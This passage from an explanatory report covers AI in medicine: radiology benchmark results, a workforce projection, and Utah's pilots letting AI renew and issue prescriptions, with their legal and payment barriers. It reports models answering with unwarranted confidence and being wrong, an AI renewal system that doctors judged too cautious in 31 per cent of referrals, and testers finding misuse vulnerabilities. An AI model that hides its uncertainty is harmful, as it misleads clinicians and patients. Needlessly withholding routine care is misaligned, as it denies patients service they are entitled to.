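One of the cases was a patient with appendicitis. GPT-5 considered several bowel problems and chose the wrong one, in which a piece of bowel slides inside the next. Gemini 3.0 Pro found the swollen appendix, ruled out five other conditions and correctly diagnosed appendicitis. The difference affects which operation the patient needs.

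The claim that Gemini overtook the trainees is doubtful because the first paper's figures for the trainees are inconsistent. It gives their overall score as 45 per cent, but also reports 57 per cent on CT, 58 on MRI and 53 on X-rays, which average about 56. If 56 is correct, Gemini scored below the trainees in the ordinary app and about level with them when it reasoned for longer. Gemini still clearly improved on GPT-5, and that improvement took only three months.

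In 2026, the same laboratory released RadLE 2.0, a larger version that tested 16 models on 200 cases. It also tests whether models report lower confidence when they are more likely to be wrong. Readers rate their confidence in each answer and can say "I don't know". A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero.

Suppose a correct answer earns ten points, a wrong answer loses ten, and "I don't know" scores zero. A reader who answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 120 right scores 400. A reader who gets 110 right and 30 wrong, and admits to not knowing the other 60, scores 800. This rule is sensible for medicine because a reader who admits doubt sends the scan to someone else, while a confident mistake may lead straight to the wrong treatment.

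On this scale, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Gemini 3 Pro made almost as many correct diagnoses as the radiologists. Several models would have scored much better if they had guessed less often. Guessing may be easier to fix than an inability to recognize what an image shows, and newer versions of the leading models have already come out.

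Models built for medicine did worse than the best general-purpose ones in Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) 2.0. They tried to answer nearly every case and were often confidently wrong. Harrison.ai reports the opposite result for its own model, but the two tests differ too much to settle which approach is better. The company tested its model on X-rays like those in a British exam, while the first version of RadLE consisted mostly of difficult CT and MRI cases.

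Both versions use cases much harder than average, which probably favors the radiologists because the cases were picked to separate experts from novices. But a reader in the first test only had to name one disease on an image that somebody had already chosen. In ordinary work, a radiologist may look through hundreds of images from one patient, decide whether anything is wrong, and compare the images with last year's scan.

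### How long does growing demand absorb the savings?

The effect on jobs depends on a simple relation:

specialists needed = cases × hours per case ÷ hours worked per specialist

A hospital group with 100,000 scans a year, at 15 minutes each, has 25,000 hours of reading. If each radiologist can spend 1,250 hours a year on it, the group needs 20 of them. If AI cuts the time per scan by 30 per cent, it needs only 14. But if the number of scans grows by 5 per cent a year, it will need 20 again after *t* years, where

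0.70 × 1.05ᵗ = 1

This gives *t* = ln(1 ÷ 0.70) ÷ ln(1.05), or about 7.3 years. With a 70 per cent cut, the group needs 6 radiologists at first and 20 again after 24.7 years.

The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions.

| Assumption | 30% cut | 70% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Scans grow 5% a year | 7.3 years | 24.7 years |
| The same, but cheaper scans also add 20% to demand at once | 3.6 years | 20.9 years |
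| Scans grow 9% a year, as complex scans did in England in 2024/25 | 4.1 years | 14.0 years |
| Scans grow 5% a year, but AI speeds up only the 48% of work that is reading | 3.2 years | 8.4 years |

In the last row, the rest of the work grows with the number of scans. In every row, the saving comes at once, but hospitals would adopt AI over several years. With gradual adoption, the need for radiologists falls only while the hours per scan shrink faster than the number of scans grows. If the number of scans grows by 5 per cent a year, the hours per scan must fall by at least 4.8 per cent a year.

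Shorter working weeks, by contrast, increase the number of radiologists needed for the same amount of work. In Britain, 41 per cent of consultant radiologists work less than full time, and the College expects half to do so by 2030.

Britain's shortage of radiologists gives them some protection against losing their jobs to AI. The College estimates that the country has 68 radiologists for every 100 it needs. If AI cut reading time by 30 per cent, the need would fall from 100 to about 86, still far more than the country has. A 70 per cent cut would lower it to 66 and roughly end the shortage. Beyond that point, jobs would be at risk. If AI did all the reading, the need would fall to 52, and almost a quarter of today's radiologists would be surplus until demand caught up.

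### Is radiology a guide to other specialties?

People often cite Hinton's forecast as a reason to doubt newer forecasts about chatbots. It does give good reason to doubt job forecasts drawn directly from test scores, but it is weaker evidence that general-purpose models will have as little effect as image classifiers did, because the classifiers could help with only a fraction of a radiologist's work.

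A general-purpose model can draft the report, summarise the patient's earlier scans, answer a question from another doctor and prepare the notes for a cancer meeting. The census suggests that AI might help most with tasks like drafting reports, where British departments use it least. If one system made both the reading and the rest of the work 30 per cent faster, growth in demand would take 7.3 years to absorb the time saved, instead of 3.2. The exposure ratings described earlier also count this wider range of tasks, but they are no better than test scores at predicting how many scans doctors will order.

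The effect on jobs could be either smaller or larger in surgery than in radiology. Models can't yet perform operations, so they would save a smaller share of a surgeon's week than of a radiologist's. But demand for operations may not grow as easily as demand for scans. A doctor can order a CT scan on a slight suspicion, with little immediate risk to the patient, while few people would have their gallbladder removed just because the operation had become cheaper. Once surgeons had used the saved time to clear the waiting list, a hospital might need fewer of them.

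If hospitals come to need fewer specialists, newly qualified doctors will probably notice first, because a department can leave posts empty when people retire. In Britain, 21 per cent of consultant radiologists are likely to retire within five years. Recruitment freezes, which seem to have little to do with AI, have already made it harder for some new radiologists to find work. Training in Britain takes 5.8 years on average, so a doctor who starts in 2026 will look for a first consultant post in about 2032. By then the models that read scans will be several generations newer than the ones in these tests.

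## Who may practise: prescription renewal by AI in Utah, liability and payment

Radiologists still look at every scan partly because a doctor usually has to sign the report. Similar rules apply throughout medicine, so a model that matched specialists in every test would still not be allowed to do their job. In January 2026 Utah began testing a relaxation of one of these rules by letting Doctronic, a company with a medical chatbot, use AI to renew prescriptions. A doctor approves each renewal at first, but the plan is to end that step.

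### What Utah agreed to

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in its *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024). The office can suspend particular state rules while a company tests a product, but only if the agency regulating the industry agrees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing.

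In the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which has been signed despite its title, the Division promises not to punish Doctronic for unlawful practice when its AI renews prescriptions as agreed, or to punish a doctor merely for being the named prescriber. The agreement doesn't give the AI a licence. Federal law still applies, and patients keep their right to sue.

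A renewal has four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national pharmacy database.
3. The chatbot asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness.
4. If the answers fit medical guidelines, the system sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, or if the information conflicts, it passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

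Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point. Each renewal costs $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore.

The contract lists 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptive pills and blood thinners. The AI may not renew controlled drugs such as opioids, change a treatment or start a new one. Doctors check its work in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
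|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

Later accounts differ on the details. Dinsmore, for example, describes the first threshold as 250 renewals for each class of drug.

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report on how many renewals its AI accepted and refused, and how often doctors agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns of.

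The contract doesn't require malpractice insurance, but the company says it has a policy that explicitly covers the AI, according to Medical Economics (2026). Its terms of service, however, disclaimed liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state's AI office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals, because Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement.

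### The first five months

Seven months into the pilot, a doctor was still approving each renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases. The first doctor to review each recommendation agreed in 91 per cent of cases. If that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97 per cent of the AI's renewal recommendations. Out of every 100 requests, the AI would therefore have renewed about 2 that no doctor approved.

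Doctors thought the AI had been too cautious in 31 per cent of the cases it referred for clinical reasons. Adam Oskowitz, who co-founded Doctronic, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might well be sensible, but the 91 per cent figure would not apply to the retuned system.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case using the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a stomach ulcer and the AI didn't ask, the doctor could easily agree with a dangerous renewal. The state has begun an independent review.

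After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to its programme page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found vulnerabilities, which the state considers unlikely to harm ordinary users. The state also said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it planned to measure most of them later.

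By the calculation used earlier for surgical robots, if all 250 patients in the first phase avoided serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2 per cent. If the next 1,000 patients avoided it too, the upper limit would fall to 0.24 per cent. In the first phase, a doctor can also stop a bad renewal, so the absence of serious harm wouldn't show that the AI was safe on its own.

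Before the launch, the main evidence was Doctronic's comparison of its AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care consultations. The treatment plans matched in 99.2 per cent of cases. But urgent care mostly concerns new problems, and renewing a prescription depends on noticing what has changed in a patient with an existing condition.

### Objections and replies

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the programme only after it had gone live. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the programme to be suspended immediately, arguing that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). For example, a blood thinner that was safe when first prescribed may be dangerous if the patient has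 since developed an ulcer.

The state replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was reviewing every renewal, and said that several medical professionals examined the plan before launch. This is a good answer for the first phase, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later ones. The AI office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

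A more specific complaint is that the AI has too little information. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it doesn't reliably show blood tests or a doctor's notes. Drug Topics (2026) reports the objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but the AI can't.

In its memorandum, the AI office replied that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little review, and Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without asking the prescriber. The office decided to encourage patients to share their medical records rather than require it, partly because about 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and a strict rule might exclude the people who most need the service.

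Part of this defence is weak. The office argued that the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the office itself describes kidney tests as relevant. The office also proposed requiring blood tests for people taking certain blood thinners or the diuretic chlorthalidone, and removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. Perrone reports that the state has since removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats.

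The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, wrote to the board in June to oppose any move to autonomous renewal without independent evidence. It pointed out that agreement with doctors doesn't by itself prove safety, and asked for studies of whether the AI misses clinically important problems. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) also backed a suspension.

Michelle Mello, who studies health law at Stanford, argues in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that the pilot deserves serious analysis. Many patients struggle to reach or afford a doctor, and many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time.

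### From renewals to first prescriptions

Even without a doctor's approval, prescription renewal is a small step towards specialist work. A clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug and dose, so the AI decides only whether to continue the treatment or call a doctor. Renewal requires no physical examination or surgery. A pharmacist can also question a bad renewal before the patient takes the drug, whereas a surgeon who cuts the wrong duct cannot undo it.

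In October 2026, a newer Utah pilot went beyond renewals by allowing Nolla Health's AI to issue first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). The system uses photographs of the patient's face and a set of medical questions to choose among pre-approved creams and other skin treatments. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. A doctor approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a doctor checks its decisions daily. After that, a doctor checks a sample each week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027, and the service costs from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

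Both dermatologists and family doctors treat acne, so this substitutes for a small and easy part of a specialist's work. Nolla hopes it will leave dermatologists more time for patients at risk of skin cancer. Whether it displaces any dermatologists depends on how many such patients are waiting.

Utah has also approved separate pilots for psychiatric drug renewals, routine refills and pelvic floor exercise plans. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's experiment, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

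Doctronic's contract lasts 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more. The parties signed it in October 2025, but the medical board dates the agreement to 6 January 2026, when the state announced it. The first term ended in October 2026 or will end in January 2027, depending on which date counts.

### Five legal barriers

Utah has relaxed only one of the rules that stand between a model and a specialist's job. The table sets out the main ones.

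| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | States license people; Utah waives enforcement for named pilots | Countries license people; a prescription must come from a regulated health professional | Only doctors and certain other registered professionals may prescribe |
| Device approval | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Most software that guides diagnosis or treatment needs an outside body's certificate | The medicines regulator oversees medical software as a device |
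| Hospital work | Each hospital decides which procedures each practitioner may do | National and hospital rules | Permanent NHS consultants must be on the specialist register |
| Liability | Mostly negligence claims under state law | Makers will be liable for defective software without proof of negligence | NHS schemes cover staff negligence; product law is unclear on software |
| Payment | Billing codes, mostly for clinicians' services | Varies; German insurers pay for some approved health apps | Mostly salaries and budgets in the NHS |

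The Utah pilots could run into trouble first over device approval, because a state can't waive federal law. Federal law exempts some software that advises doctors, provided the doctor can check the reasons for its advice. That exemption fits poorly with software that deals directly with patients and acts on its own. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA said it had not authorised any AI chatbots but has indicated that it will largely leave them alone.

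For surgery, hospital rules matter more than state licensing. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, requires hospitals to list which operations each practitioner may perform, based on that person's competence. A robot counts as equipment used by a surgeon with permission to operate, so a hospital couldn't simply add it to the list, even if a state licensed it.

Malpractice law also assumes that a person makes the decisions. Courts normally ask whether a doctor acted as a competent doctor would have. If no doctor took part, the patient would probably sue the company, and the court would have to decide what standard to apply. The European Union's new rules on defective products explicitly cover software and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. They should make it easier to claim against a developer, though the patient still has to show that the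 software was defective and caused the harm.

Payment is a barrier even for a legal and safe system. American insurers pay for most care through codes that assume a clinician did the work. One exception, introduced in 2021, covers purpose-built image classifiers that examine photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and report the result without a doctor. No comparable code exists for a general-purpose model that replaces a surgeon's consultation. Doctronic avoids the problem by charging patients directly.

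#### Bills for and against

Some lawmakers want to give AI a permanent legal role. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have proposed licensing AI medical services. Perrone reports that many of these state bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, who also co-founded the software company Palantir. Like Utah, Texas and Wyoming are waiving some rules for AI.

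Other states have restricted the use of AI in health care. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from using titles or wording that suggest a licensed clinician is providing the care. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that prohibits AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. These restrictions affect specialists' jobs differently, because Illinois's rule reserves a task for people, while a state could adopt California's rule and still let AI prescribe, as long as patients knew they were dealing with AI.

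### Who gains when a model takes over a task?

The answer depends on how the specialist is paid. Suppose a specialist gives 1,000 half-hour consultations a year at $150 each, and a model can do the same work for $10 per consultation.

| Arrangement | Specialist | Whoever pays for the care |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer pays $150 if the specialist signs, which takes five minutes | Earns $140,000 after paying for the model, and gains 417 hours | Saves nothing |
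| Insurer pays $10 for the model and nothing to the specialist | Loses $150,000 in fees and gains 500 hours | Saves $140,000 |
| Hospital has a fixed budget and pays the specialist a salary | Earns the same and gains 500 hours | Hospital spends $10,000 and can treat more patients or hire fewer specialists |

Under the first arrangement, specialists have a strong reason to welcome AI and insist on signing its work. With enough demand, they could use the 417 hours to sign another 5,000 consultations, and the insurer's bill would rise sixfold. The insurer would presumably cut the fee before then. The second arrangement saves the insurer the most money and gives specialists the most reason to resist.

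Under fixed budgets, which are common in the NHS, specialists need not fear losing fees, but a hospital can more easily respond to saved time by leaving a post unfilled. Whether it does so depends largely on how many patients are waiting. Where the staff shortage is as large as in British radiology, a hospital has good reason to use the saved hours for patients.

Mello points out that American doctors often renew prescriptions without pay when patients ask by email. Handing renewals to a machine could therefore save doctors time without reducing their incomes much. Doctors do charge for acne consultations, so if opposition is mainly about money, dermatologists should object more strongly to Nolla than family doctors do to Doctronic. Oskowitz wants AI to go further, ordering tests and analysing results so that a doctor can manage thousands more patients. That would mean fewer doctors unless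 the number of patients grew to match.

### Protecting patients or protecting incomes

Adam Meier, Cicero's director for health policy, told Perrone that resistance to medical AI comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. A profession can slow its replacement by machines even when they are cheaper, partly because its members sit on licensing boards and advise lawmakers. Hospitals can't give software a task that the law reserves for licence holders, and they have little financial reason to use software if insurers pay only for licensed clinicians.

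The rules on who may prescribe can change. Utah has already extended the right to prescribe to nurse practitioners, physician assistants, pharmacists and psychologists to ease the burden on doctors, according to Doctronic's proposal to the state. But these are all trained professionals whom a board can discipline or bar from practice.

The argument for protecting patients is that they often can't judge whether medical advice is good until it's too late. Licensing checks a doctor's training beforehand and gives the patient someone to hold responsible afterwards. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, doesn't oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. He compares the present approach to American medicine in the early twentieth century, before the profession agreed on national standards for training.

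Both explanations are probably partly right, since a rule can protect both patients and incomes. One way to tell them apart is to ask what evidence would change an organisation's position. The American College of Physicians asks for evidence that researchers could supply, such as independent studies of safety and fairness. But it also insists on physician oversight and says AI should support clinicians' decisions without replacing them. That condition could remain however well the AI performed. It would be hard to defend on safety grounds if the doctor's involvement made the answers worse, as it did in some studies of doctors working with models.

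Commenting on Doctronic, the American Medical Association, the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, warned that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes". It too wants a physician involved whenever AI advises on care. Surgeons' organisations particularly stress personal responsibility, as in the American and English standards described earlier. Under those standards, a model could help prepare the case review and the consent discussion, but a surgeon would still have to be responsible for the result.

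### Would patients accept AI in a specialist's place?

In a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults in December 2022, 60 per cent said they would be uncomfortable if their own healthcare provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. About 65 per cent would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening, but only 40 per cent would want an AI-driven robot used in their own surgery. ChatGPT was a few weeks old, so most respondents had probably never used a chatbot like it. The survey also asked about AI used by a doctor or in a procedure, and people might be warier still of AI with no doctor involved. The studies of surgical consent in Britain and of AMIE in Boston likewise found that people could accept AI in a medical role without being fully satisfied with it or trusting it.

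People may act differently from how they answer surveys. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", with many patients returning to renew a second or third drug. These patients had chosen to try the service, so they were probably more open to AI than most people, and they were renewing drugs they already took. Someone willing to pay a chatbot $4 to renew a statin may still want to meet the surgeon who will remove their gallbladder. But many might start with a model if it could advise them today and the surgeon couldn't see them for six months.
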